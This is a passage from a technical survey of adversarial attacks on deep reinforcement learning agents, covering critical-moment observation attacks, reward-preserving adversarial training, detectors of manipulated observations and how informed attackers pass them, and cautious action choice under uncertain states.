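An attacker can also concentrate on the most important parts of an observation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2025) illustrates this with a wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. The robot still reached the goal when the attack spread its alterations evenly across the sensor readings, but it ran into hazards and failed when the attack concentrated the same budget on the readings from the front.

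The STAR attack trains a network to reduce the victim's reward by marking each number in the observation as critical or redundant. The attack changes the critical numbers more, and the gradient sets the direction of each change, as in FGSM. Despite the phrase "state-aware" in the paper's title, STAR isn't a few-step attack, because it doesn't select a few time steps to attack.

STAR cut the average reward per step by 34% for one simulated four-legged robot and 37% for another, while the best rival attack cut it by 28% and 31%. For the second robot, the paper reports larger cuts of 45% for STAR and 38% for the rival because it divides by the first robot's reward without an attack. The second robot went from falling about once every 4,000 control steps to once every 134.

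The paper's theory gives little support to these results. Its conditions for a successful attack depend on the total change in the agent's action probabilities. As written, that total is always zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the increases and decreases cancel.

In the same 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that training on attacks of this kind can make agents more robust. But the robots in their comparison had ordinary PPO policies, so the damage STAR did doesn't show whether retraining on it would help. The existing smoothness penalty would be a strong baseline for such an experiment, because every change STAR makes lies within the attack radius, and the penalty already searches that whole range for the alteration that changes the policy's response most.

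## Adjusting attack strength so that the task stays solvable

An agent needs practice against attacks in critical states, but attacks there can leave it with nothing to learn from. Attacks during training had already ruined some of the robots that Zhang and colleagues tested. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue that no single attack strength suits every state, because an alteration that does little harm in one state may make the task impossible in another. Their method therefore weakens the attack in states where a strong one would leave the agent no way to succeed.

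### The narrow bridge

Suppose an agent has to cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. On the open ground before the bridge, neighbouring positions lead to similar outcomes, so the agent can recover even if an attacker corrupts nearly all of its observation. On the bridge, it needs to know exactly where it is. If the attacker corrupts the whole observation there, and the agent has no other clue to its position, it will keep falling off however long it trains.

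Whether a designer should attack the bridge during training depends on the other routes. If a detour earns only slightly less reward, strong attacks on the bridge usefully teach the agent to go around. Schott and colleagues call this preference for safer routes global robustness. If the bridge is the only way across, the attack has to stay weak enough for some policy to cross it. The agent can then learn to cope with a partly false observation, which they call local robustness. Under a stronger attack every attempt fails, so the agent can't learn from the rewards which actions were better.

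The corner on the TORCS lap partly fits both cases, because the car can't avoid the corner but can drive through it more slowly. Retraining on the critical point attack could teach the car to slow down, if a slower car would get through the corner despite the altered observation. If it wouldn't, the car would crash there on every lap and learn little about the rest of the track.

### The share of value an attack must leave

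Schott and colleagues call an attack α-reward-preserving if, for every state s and action a:

Q_attack(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + α · (Q_normal(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a))

Q_normal is the value of the best policy when there is no attacker, Q_worst is the value of the best policy against the strongest attack allowed, and Q_attack is the value of the best policy against the attack in question. The worst-case value in WocaR-RL instead describes the agent's current policy.

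If the normal value is 10, the worst-case value is −10 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a value of at least −10 + 0.6 × 20 = 2 under attack. The attacker cannot lower the achievable value at all when α = 1, and can use its full strength everywhere when α = 0.

The rule also affects which route the agent learns to take. The next table uses invented values for the bridge and two detours, again with α = 0.6.

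| Route | Normal value | Worst-case value | Value the attack must leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Detour that is safe under attack | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Detour that is just as exposed | 8 | −10 | 0.8 |

If the attacker pushes each route down to its limit, the agent prefers the safe detour to the bridge and the bridge to the exposed detour. In general, the agent switches routes when the improvement in worst-case value is more than α/(1−α) times the normal value it gives up, plus a correction for routes that the attacker can't push all the way down. For α = 0.6, that factor is 1.5. Switching to the safe detour lowers the normal value by 2 points and raises the worst-case value by 14, which is well over 1.5 times as much.

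Schott and colleagues prove that if the strongest attack allowed ruins every route equally, the rule only rescales the normal values, and the agent keeps its original preferences. In the example of the exposed detour, a designer who raises the maximum strength to make the agent more cautious could therefore get one that no longer takes the detour. The maximum has to be low enough that some routes remain safer than others.

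Schott and colleagues illustrate the rule on a small grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for entering certain cells. The attacker changes where the agent's moves take it, not what it observes. A planner that prepared for the worst possible changes was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the planner reached the goal while still allowing for some interference. Both planners were given the rules of the grid in advance, so the example doesn't test whether an agent could learn such a route. The procedure may also find a solution that isn't the best available.

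### Picking the strength with a critic

For a robot with a neural network policy, nobody can compute the best policy against every possible attack. Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent in its place, and train a critic to estimate the return this copy would earn after an alteration of a given strength. A second critic estimates its return with no attack and with constant attacks at full strength. At each training step, the method does the following:

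1. It computes the minimum acceptable value from the second critic's two estimates and α.
2. It uses the first critic to score 40 possible strengths. The largest is the maximum allowed, and each of the others is three quarters of the one before.
3. It finds the largest strength that leaves at least the minimum value.
4. It draws the actual strength at random from a distribution that puts 99% of the probability below that limit.
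5. It alters the observation by that amount, in a direction that a separate gradient attack supplies.

The following estimates for two states are invented and use α = 0.6 and a maximum strength of 0.5. The bridge has the same normal and worst-case values as before, so its minimum is 2. Open ground on the far side has a normal value of 10 and a worst-case value of 4, so its minimum is 7.6.

| Strength | Estimated value on the bridge | Estimated value on open ground |
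|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −7 | 8.0 |
| 0.38 | −4 | 8.4 |
| 0.28 | −1 | 8.8 |
| 0.21 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 9.4 |

The method would allow a strength of 0.5 on open ground but only 0.16 on the bridge. The strengths it used would usually be much smaller because the random draw favours low values, averaging about 0.11 on open ground and 0.03 on the bridge. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this is more conservative than attacking at the limit, and suggest lowering α to compensate. Occasional stronger draws keep the critics accurate across the whole range.

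The definition concerns what the best possible policy could still achieve under attack, but the critic estimates what a recent copy of the agent would achieve. If the agent hasn't yet learned to cross the bridge under a moderate attack, the critic will rate that attack as too strong, even if a better policy could cope with it. The limit on attack strength can rise as the agent improves.

Earlier methods also varied the attack's strength during training, but based it on the agent's overall progress. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) strengthens the attacker's influence while the agent is doing well and weakens it when training falters. This can prevent a general collapse in performance, but an agent that performs well on average may still face an attack it cannot overcome when it is on the bridge.

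### Training at one strength and testing at another

Schott and colleagues tested their method on HalfCheetah. They trained a SAC agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million with altered observations, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They measured attack strength as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the readings. Most of the earlier experiments capped the change to each reading separately, so their attack radii aren't comparable with these strengths.

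They first checked that α controlled the attack without retraining the agent. As α rose towards 1, the attacks became milder and the agent's return approached its clean return. They then retrained agents with the adaptive method and compared them with agents retrained at a constant strength or at strengths drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. The tests covered attack strengths from 0 to 0.2.

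Agents trained at one constant strength were robust mainly near that strength, and those trained at a large one also lost much of their clean return. Training with random strengths made agents robust to a wider range. The adaptive method did better still and kept a high clean return. It worked well with α from about 0.3 to 0.7 and best at 0.6, although the first version of the paper favoured 0.7. At some test strengths, an agent trained for those particular conditions did slightly better than the adaptive agent, but the specialised agent did worse without an attack or under stronger ones.

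Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, found a similar specialisation when they disturbed the joint commands of simulated legged robots. The robots were most robust when the disturbances in training matched those in the test. Steadily raising the probability of a disturbance during training lowered the robots' normal performance, and adjusting that probability based on their recent performance made this loss smaller.

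The HalfCheetah comparison leaves some doubt about why the adaptive method won. The adaptive method draws mostly weak alterations and occasionally strong ones, while the random baseline draws every strength equally often. Part of the advantage could come from that mixture rather than from fitting the strength to the state. A baseline that used the same mixture in every state would separate the two explanations. Schott and colleagues also tuned α and two strength limits for their own method but only one limit for the random baseline, so they had more chances to find a good setting for their method.

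HalfCheetah is also an odd test of the bridge argument because it has no obvious equivalent of the bridge. By default, an episode runs for its full 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation. Hopper or Walker2d would be a harder test of whether limiting attacks in dangerous states keeps the task learnable.

### When attacks in dangerous states help

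Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. Their attacker applies physical forces to a simulated robot but does not alter its observations. They score the robot's danger from features such as its speed and torso height, then adjust the attacker's reward according to that score.

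In one experiment, two-legged robots learned to run while facing attackers that became weaker in high-risk states, became stronger there, or ignored risk. Over five seeds, the robots whose attackers weakened in high-risk states earned the highest returns, with less variation between runs. Stronger attacks in those states badly destabilised training. Under an ordinary attacker, the robot spent much of its training slumped and barely moving, so it got little practice at running.

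Wu and colleagues' complete method also steadies the agent's value estimates. To test it, they froze each trained robot and trained a new attacker against it. In the running task, their robot's average reward was 300, compared with 258 for the best of the other adversarially trained robots. The standard deviations were close to 50, so the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. Their risk score mostly identifies robots that are already falling or have stopped moving, whereas an agent on the bridge may be upright and fully in control until the attack. The experiment therefore supports weakening the attack after things have gone wrong more clearly than just before.

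Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got good results by attacking at critical moments. They trained teams of units to fight in the video game StarCraft II against an attacker that could replace the units' actions on a limited number of steps per battle, four or eight in most scenarios. The attacker used a prediction model to search up to 20 steps ahead for moments when an attack would most reduce the team's expected return. It then disrupted one unit, followed by the teammates most likely to help it.

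Under this attack, teams with no adversarial training won 39.4% of their battles, teams trained on random attacks won 63.5%, and teams trained on the attack itself won 93.4%. The last group also won 99.4% of battles without an attack, so the training did not visibly hurt their normal performance. Part of the improvement comes from choosing which units to disrupt. Timing also mattered in the two scenarios where Lee and colleagues tested it. Teams trained with the same number of attacks at random moments were less robust.

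The two results are compatible if the important difference is whether the agent can still recover. In one of the StarCraft battles, the units that weren't under attack learned to protect those that were, so the team could work around the attack. The attack budget also left the rest of the battle undisturbed. In one scenario, learning deteriorated when Lee and colleagues let the attacker disrupt too many units at once.

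They also varied how strictly the attacker kept to the most damaging moments. Teams did best when the attacker favoured critical moments without always choosing them. They did worse when it nearly always chose the same few steps, because they were less prepared for other attacks, and also when it spread its attacks almost evenly. Teams therefore seem to specialise to the timing of attacks as well as their strength, so retraining a car only on the worst step of each lap may leave it less prepared for attacks at other steps.

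### Retraining on critical-point attacks

The evidence doesn't rule out retraining on critical-point attacks, but a designer should first check whether any policy could withstand them. In a simulator, the designer can freeze the attack, train a new agent against it for as long as practical, and see whether that agent gets through the corner. A success proves the task is still solvable, while repeated failure is weaker evidence that it isn't, since the agent may simply have learned badly.

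Schott and colleagues didn't test few-step attacks. Their method varies the strength of each alteration but doesn't limit how many observations the attacker may alter, and in practice it alters nearly all of them. Their test attacks pushed observations in random directions or followed gradients one step at a time, and none used an attacker trained against the finished agent to plan when to attack. They tested attacks that change the environment's dynamics only in the grid example and left other experiments on them for future work.

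As with ATLA, a designer could add a step budget, here by giving the critic the number of alterations the attacker has left. The attacker could then attack at full strength in the corner if the car could still recover, and otherwise use a weaker alteration or wait. The car would face isolated attacks without losing every lap.

A designer could weaken the training attacks in the corner and still use WocaR-RL's importance weights there, because the weights strengthen a penalty without making the car crash during training.

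A real attacker has no reason to weaken its attack at the bridge, but an agent trained with reward-preserving attacks gets the least practice against strong alterations in the states where they would do the most damage. The agent may learn to avoid those states if another route exists. If there is no other route and no policy can cross with a false observation, further retraining won't help, and the designer has to give the agent better information, for example from a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

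## Detecting and repairing manipulated observations

An agent can sometimes notice a false reading without a second sensor by comparing it with earlier readings or with what accurate observations usually look like. A detector is a program that makes such a comparison and raises an alarm when an observation looks wrong. Most detectors leave the policy unchanged, so a designer can add one to an already trained agent. Few-step attacks are hard to detect, though, because they alter so few observations.

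### One chance to raise the alarm

Suppose a detector catches each altered observation with probability d, independently of the others. It then catches an attack on k observations at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

| Altered observations | d = 0.05 | d = 0.50 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

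A poor detector with d = 0.05 would almost always catch the older attack on the TORCS car, which needed about 80 steps, but would catch the one-step critical point attack only 5% of the time. The formula probably overstates how often the detector would catch long attacks, because consecutive frames look alike and a detector that misses one will often miss the next.

A long attack also gives the defender time to react. With d = 0.05, the first alarm comes after 20 altered observations on average, which leaves 60 more steps. In a one-step attack, the single altered observation does the damage, so the detector must finish checking it before the agent acts, and the agent must have an alternative action available.

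False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, a clean lap of 400 steps produces four alarms on average, and 98% of clean laps produce at least one. If one lap in 100 contains a single altered observation, and the detector catches 99% of those, only about one alarm in 400 is real. The agent will use its fallback action mostly when no observation has been altered.

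If the forced action would cost L and the fallback action costs F, the expected loss from one altered observation is:

(1 − d) · L + d · F

In the invented steering example, an attacker with a radius of 0.30 could make the car steer right in a left-hand corner, which loses 45 points. Suppose the detector catches the attack with probability d = 0.9, and the car drives straight on whenever the alarm sounds, which loses 8 points in that corner. The expected loss falls from 45 to 11.7. If the car could instead recover its true position after each alarm and steer correctly, the expected loss would be 4.5.

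The fallback also loses points on clean laps. With 30 corner steps like that one, and 370 steps on the straight where driving straight on loses 1 point, a 1% false alarm rate loses about 6 points per lap. The defence saves about 33 points during an attack, so it raises the average score only if attackers strike on more than about 18% of laps. A better fallback would change that figure a great deal.

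Because the attacker chooses when to attack, the relevant d is the detection rate at critical states. The average over all frames can be high even if the detector works badly in some of those states.

### Unusual features

One way to recognise an altered observation is to measure how far it lies from clean ones. Comparing raw pixels would be a poor way to do this, since the alterations are faint. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, which they call features. They reduce these from 512 to 50, then compute:

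M(s) = min over a of (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ)

Here f(s) is the list of features, and μₐ and Σₐ are their mean and covariance over observations for which the policy chose action a. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction, so even a small deviation scores high if that combination of features rarely varies. If the features for each action followed a normal distribution, at most 5% of clean observations would score above 67.5, so the detector raises an alarm above that value.

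Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this on six Atari games, using sets of observations that were half clean and half altered. The detector was right 88% to 99.8% of the time for FGSM alterations. It did much worse with faint random noise, often no better than guessing. That makes sense, because the features feed directly into the choice of action, so an alteration meant to change the action has to change them.

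A second version of the detector estimates the means and covariances from the most tightly clustered part of the data, so that stray observations don't distort them. It was much better at recognising noise. In Enduro, however, it scored 95.9% on five of the six kinds of outlier, which is what a detector would score if it caught every outlier and flagged 8.2% of clean frames. If that is the explanation, it would raise about 33 false alarms on a 400-step lap.

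### Traces of the attacker's search

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for signs that somebody has optimised the observation. Let J(s) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action. Their detector takes a small step η based on the sign of the gradient of J and checks how far a straight-line forecast misses:

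ℒ(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η]

ℒ measures the curvature of J. It is usually negative for clean observations, which means that J bends downwards, and higher for altered ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain the difference by modelling the attack as a search that minimises an error plus a penalty for moving away from the true observation. If the search ends at a local minimum, the error can't curve steeply downwards in any direction, because a further small change would then improve the attack. Training doesn't move clean observations to such a minimum, because it adjusts only the network's weights.

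Real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, but tests on seven Atari games supported the prediction. The detector records the mean and spread of ℒ during a clean run, then flags observations whose ℒ is too far from the mean. This takes one gradient and two passes through the network. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught at least 99.4% of FGSM alterations in every game.

The Carlini–Wagner method, which the timed attacks of 2017 and 2020 both used, was harder to detect. The table shows the share of alterations made with this method that the detector flagged, first when the attacker didn't know about the detector and then when the attacker also tried to keep ℒ low. The last column gives the chance that two alterations by the informed attacker would both go undetected, if the detector's errors were independent.

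| Game | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware | Two alterations both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 91.0% | 65.0% | 12% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% | 2% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% | 31% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% | 38% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% | 8% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% | 8% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% | 12% |

The critical point attack needed two consecutive alterations in Pong, so this detector might stop it more than nine times in ten if the agent responded well to the alarm. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen didn't propose a response, and they reported detection rates but not the returns a defended agent would earn.

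The more often the informed attacker's alterations passed the detector, the less often they changed the agent's action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect. The search for such alterations took up to 30,000 iterations, which would be far too slow between two frames of a live game.

### Comparing an observation with the one expected

A detector that examines one observation at a time can't tell whether it fits what came before. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the next frame of a game from the last few frames and actions. When the real frame arrives, the defence does the following:

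1. It runs the policy on the received frame and on the predicted one.
2. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, it treats the received frame as altered, and the agent acts on the predicted frame.

The defence therefore includes a fallback. It also compares actions instead of pixels, so harmless alterations don't trigger it.

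In theory, this method is very well suited to detecting a one-step attack. If the earlier frames were accurate, the attacker cannot influence the prediction. To force a harmful action, the attacker has to move the policy's probabilities away from those for the predicted frame, which sets off the alarm. If the policy was almost certain of the right action, making it prefer another changes the probabilities by at least about 1 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

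Lin, Liu and colleagues trained a prediction network on a million frames for each of five Atari games. They attacked with a perturbation radius of 0.003 and counted only alterations that changed the agent's action, since including failed attempts could overstate a detector's performance. Their method compared favourably with three detectors designed for image classifiers, and the agents still scored well when a large share of the frames had been manipulated.

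The method depends on accurate frame prediction. In Pong, detection improved as the prediction network became more accurate. Lin, Liu and colleagues say the method suits games and controlled settings, where an accurate model is possible. But on a road, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked car. The predicted frame wouldn't show the pedestrian, so the agent might dismiss the accurate image as an attack and act on the predicted one, which shows an empty road.

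Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested visual foresight against universal perturbations, fixed patterns that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. These patterns were not designed to beat visual foresight. In Pong, with a radius of 0.01, the defended agent kept its perfect score of 21 under FGSM, but it scored between 0 and 1 under two universal attacks and −21 under a third, the same score as an undefended agent.

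A universal pattern also corrupts the earlier frames used to make the prediction. A one-step attacker can't do this, but an attacker with a slightly larger budget could. The prediction in this test used three earlier frames, so corrupting all three and then the current frame would take four alterations. Lin, Liu and colleagues correctly argue that the extra steps make the attacker easier to detect, but four is still within the budget of five that Sun and colleagues gave their antagonist in 2020.

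### Watching the agent's actions

Tekgul and colleagues also built their own detector, AD³, which monitors the agent's actions rather than its observations. During 12 clean episodes, it records how often each action follows every other action. When the agent is in use, AD³ keeps the same record for the current episode and raises an alarm if the two records differ too much for too long.

In Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks in every test without a false alarm. It did less well in Freeway, where some attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions, and in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before AD³ had enough data. Tekgul and colleagues suggest suspending the game when AD³ raises an alarm. With games suspended this way, a DQN agent with AD³ lost none of its Pong games at radii of 0.01 and 0.02.

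AD³'s best settings skipped the first 400 steps and then used a window of 200. On the TORCS lap, detection would start only when the lap was over. This limitation comes from the design, not the settings, because one forced action barely changes a record of hundreds. Tekgul and colleagues say that attacks on a limited number of states are outside their paper's scope. For a few-step attack, AD³ could at most help an investigator afterwards, and even then one odd action would be hard to find.

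### Repairing the observation

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, trained separate networks to detect and repair altered observations. Both networks compress a sequence of observations and rebuild it. The detector learns to rebuild clean sequences, and it raises an alarm when any number in the latest observation differs too much from the rebuilt version. The denoiser learns to turn altered observations back into clean ones. The agent acts on the denoiser's output only after an alarm.

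The denoiser learns from altered observations, which Xiong and colleagues produced by recording at least 10,000 clean episodes for each task and then running attacks on the recordings. This training didn't require making a robot fall, which would matter to a designer working with real machines.

They tested the defence on five MuJoCo robots, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3. The weakest detector was right on 95% of clean observations, so it could raise about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. Even so, the defended robots kept between 91% and 100% of their clean return. Acting on a repaired observation reduces the return only slightly when the repair is close to the truth, and a sensitive detector needs this kind of fallback because of its false alarms. In most tests, the detectors missed less than 4% of altered observations.

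The next table gives the lowest return of the PPO policies across four attacks, alongside results for ATLA, which trains an agent and an attacker alternately.

| Task | No defence | Detection and denoising | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 |

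Xiong and colleagues report that their defence had a better worst result than ATLA in five of ten comparisons. Four of those five wins came from the TD3 policies, although ATLA uses PPO. When both used PPO, ATLA did better in four of five tasks. The comparison also favours the new defence because the attacks didn't account for its detector or denoiser, whereas the ATLA agent has no extra component to account for.

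The attackers chose to attack when the agent's value function predicted a low return, and Xiong and colleagues tuned them to attack as rarely as possible while still doing serious damage. The paper doesn't report how many observations they altered. A low predicted return often means that the robot is already about to fall, so these attackers may act later than a planned few-step attack would.

### Rounding without detection

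A designer can avoid having to detect altered observations by repairing all observations. The simplest repair is rounding, which removes many small alterations before they reach the policy.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) replace each number in the observation with the nearest of a few levels. They use 8 or 16 levels for robots and 4 for Atari pixels. The levels are learned from the data, so they lie close together where readings are common. The policy trains on the rounded values from the start.

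Suppose the levels for the car's distance from the centre line are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. A true reading of 0.15 rounds to 0.2. An attacker with a radius of 0.03 can show anything from 0.12 to 0.18, but all of those readings also round to 0.2, so the attack has no effect. With a radius of 0.10, the attacker can push the reading below 0.1, where it rounds to 0.

In five robot tasks, rounding raised the robustness score of agents trained with SAC by about 11 points. This score averages the return over many attack radii, on a scale of 0 to 100. Evenly spaced levels helped less than learned ones. Adding learned levels to agents that already had a smoothness penalty raised the score by between 0.5 and 6 points. The method increased training time by only about 5%. In Freeway, an attack with a radius of 3/255 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's return to zero, but with rounding the return stayed at 32.9.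 In Pong, the method failed at a radius of 10/255. Fewer levels generally made the agents more robust, but too few lowered the clean return.

Near a boundary between two levels, rounding turns a small alteration into a large one, which an attacker with good timing could exploit. A true reading of 0.11 also becomes 0.2, but lowering it by just over 0.01 makes it round to 0. If readings are spread evenly and the levels are 0.2 apart, an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can change the rounded value of one reading in ten. For a robot with 17 independent readings, at least one would be close enough to a boundary on 83% of steps. That reading may not matter, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once can wait until one that does is near a boundary. The attacks in the experiments struck at every step and didn't look for such moments.

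### Attackers who know about the detector

Several of the image classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated were detectors. There is less evidence about detectors for reinforcement learning agents, because only Xiong and colleagues, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, tested their own detectors against attacks that used full knowledge of the detector.

In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the informed attack lowered the defended return by at most 28%, and in 23 of 40 tests the return rose, in one case by 63%. An informed attacker can always fall back on the uninformed attack, so a well-designed informed attack shouldn't do worse. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to fool the policy and a partly random detector at the same time. Another possible reason is that three of the four attacks, as the appendix defines them, maximise the distance between the rebuilt observation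 and the true one, which is a less direct way to pass the detector than minimising the gap that sets off the alarm. The 28% figure is therefore weak evidence of how far a better attacker could lower the return.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test alterations privately and send only one that passes, so having many steps in an episode helps the attacker by providing more chances. Suppose the detector would catch 85% of alterations, and the corner has 30 steps at which one alteration would wreck the car. If the detector's errors were independent, the chance that at least one alteration would pass is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or more than 99%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but a high average detection rate is not enough to stop this attacker.

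Randomness in the detector makes an attacker's private tests less reliable, because an alteration that passes once may not pass again. This could be a good reason to add randomness, although the attacker can respond by choosing alterations that pass on most tries.

Non-differentiable defences, such as rounding, offer less protection than they seem to. Luu and colleagues count non-differentiability as an advantage because it obstructs gradient-based attacks. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen met the same obstacle when attacking their own detector, which uses the sign of a gradient. They replaced the sign with a smooth approximation while computing the attack, and this worked better than attacking a fully smooth version of the detector.

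### Altered images that look natural

A detector may learn to recognise the faint patterns that FGSM and similar methods produce, but an attacker can use other methods. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate a new image with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture in small steps. Their attack, SHIFT, has no fixed attack radius. It steers the process towards images that make the agent choose a bad action and that look ordinary to an autoencoder trained on clean frames.

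SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and alters it, for example by removing the pedestrians from a crossing. SHIFT-I starts from what the agent has already been shown and builds an imaginary journey, for example one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

Sun, Liu and colleagues used Freeway to test an agent that combines a diffusion-based denoiser with a cautious policy. It earned 29.0 under PGD with a radius of 15/255, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. The autoencoder's error was 4.4 for the PGD images and about 1 for both kinds of SHIFT image, so a detector based on that error would flag PGD first. But SHIFT had optimised its images against this autoencoder, so the result shows only that an attacker can pass a detector it knows, not that the images would pass other detectors.

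These attacks needed many steps. When SHIFT-O altered a quarter of the frames instead of all of them, it chose those with the widest gap between action values, which WocaR-RL uses as a weight in its defence. In the game Doom, an agent with a different diffusion-based denoiser scored −185 when every frame was false and 65 when a quarter were, compared with 75 for an ordinary, unattacked agent. SHIFT-I has no comparable test because it continues to show generated images between attacks to keep the imagined trajectory consistent.

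An attacker who alters only one frame would find it harder to make that frame consistent with the ones around it. If a pedestrian appears in one frame and is missing from the next, a detector that compares frames could notice the change. Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a disappearance could reveal SHIFT-O, and that a single true frame could reveal SHIFT-I. A history check therefore seems a better defence against a one-step attack than against a long one. It would help less if the attacker only shifted the car's apparent position by a few centimetres.

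Even changes made without regard to the policy, such as a small rotation of the image, can do damage. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that such changes lowered agents' returns about as much as the strongest conventional attacks, while looking more similar to the original image. Rotating an image doesn't involve following the network's gradients, so the theory behind the curvature detector gives no reason to expect the detector to flag it. An autoencoder might do better, since in the Freeway tests its error on images rotated by one degree was 6.4, higher than its error on PGD images.

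A designer could run several detectors together, since different attacks leave different traces, but each detector adds false alarms. Two detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, could produce up to eight false alarms on a lap with no attack.

### What the detector tests leave open

None of these studies tested a detector or a repair method against an attacker limited to one to five steps per episode. The table shows what they tested instead.

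| Defence | Observations altered | Tested with an informed attacker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based detector | half of a set of separate frames | no | none for a finished policy |
| Curvature-based detector | frames scored one at a time | yes | none |
| Visual foresight | half the steps on average in detection tests, up to all in others | no | act on the predicted frame |
| AD³ | all or nearly all steps | no | suspend the game |
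| Detection and denoising | chosen moments, number not reported | yes | act on the repaired observation |
| Learned rounding | every step | not reported | none needed |

The two detectors that score single frames come closest, because a designer can put their detection rates into the formula for k altered observations. But those rates are averages over ordinary frames, so they may not hold for the critical frames that an attacker picks.

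A designer could fill this gap by training a few-step antagonist against the policy, the detector and the fallback together, and giving it a copy of the detector on which to test its alterations. The designer should then compare the agent's return with and without the defence, both under attack and on clean episodes, because a detection rate alone doesn't measure the return lost to false alarms or to the agent's response after a real one.

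## Choosing actions when the true state is uncertain

A detector is meant to identify false observations. An agent can act cautiously without knowing whether an observation is false by choosing the action whose lowest value across the possible true states is highest.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the rule to trained DQN agents. On a version of CartPole, an attack with a radius of 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's return from the maximum of 200 to 105, and the rule restored it to 200. The attacker assumed that the agent would trust its observations, so the attack wasn't adapted to the defence.

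The designer must also choose how large an attack radius the agent should allow for. In a task that required getting past another moving agent, allowing for far too large a radius made the agent run away and never reach its goal, even when its observations were accurate.

Everett and colleagues' agent considers every state within the radius, including states it couldn't have reached from its previous state. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) use the agent's history to rule these out. Their agent keeps a belief, the set of true states consistent with its observations and actions so far.

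### One step on a grid

Venkatesh and colleagues tested this method on a grid small enough to follow by hand. The columns run from A to E and the rows from 1 to 5, starting at the top, with gold at D1 and a bomb at D5. Reaching the gold earns 10 points, hitting the bomb loses 10, and either one ends the game. Every other move loses 1 point. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any cell directly above, below or beside it.

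Suppose the agent starts in C5, next to the bomb, and the attacker reports B5. The agent's belief starts as the whole grid, and the agent keeps only the cells from which the attacker could have reported B5, which are A5, B4, B5 and C5. It then compares the actions. The values below follow from the rules of the grid if nobody attacks after this step.

| Possible true cell | Up | Right | Left | Down |
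|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C5 | 6 | −10 | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest value | 4 | −10 | 3 | 3 |

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value in the cell it observes. In B5, up and right are equally good, so it might go right and hit the bomb, while the cautious agent goes up.

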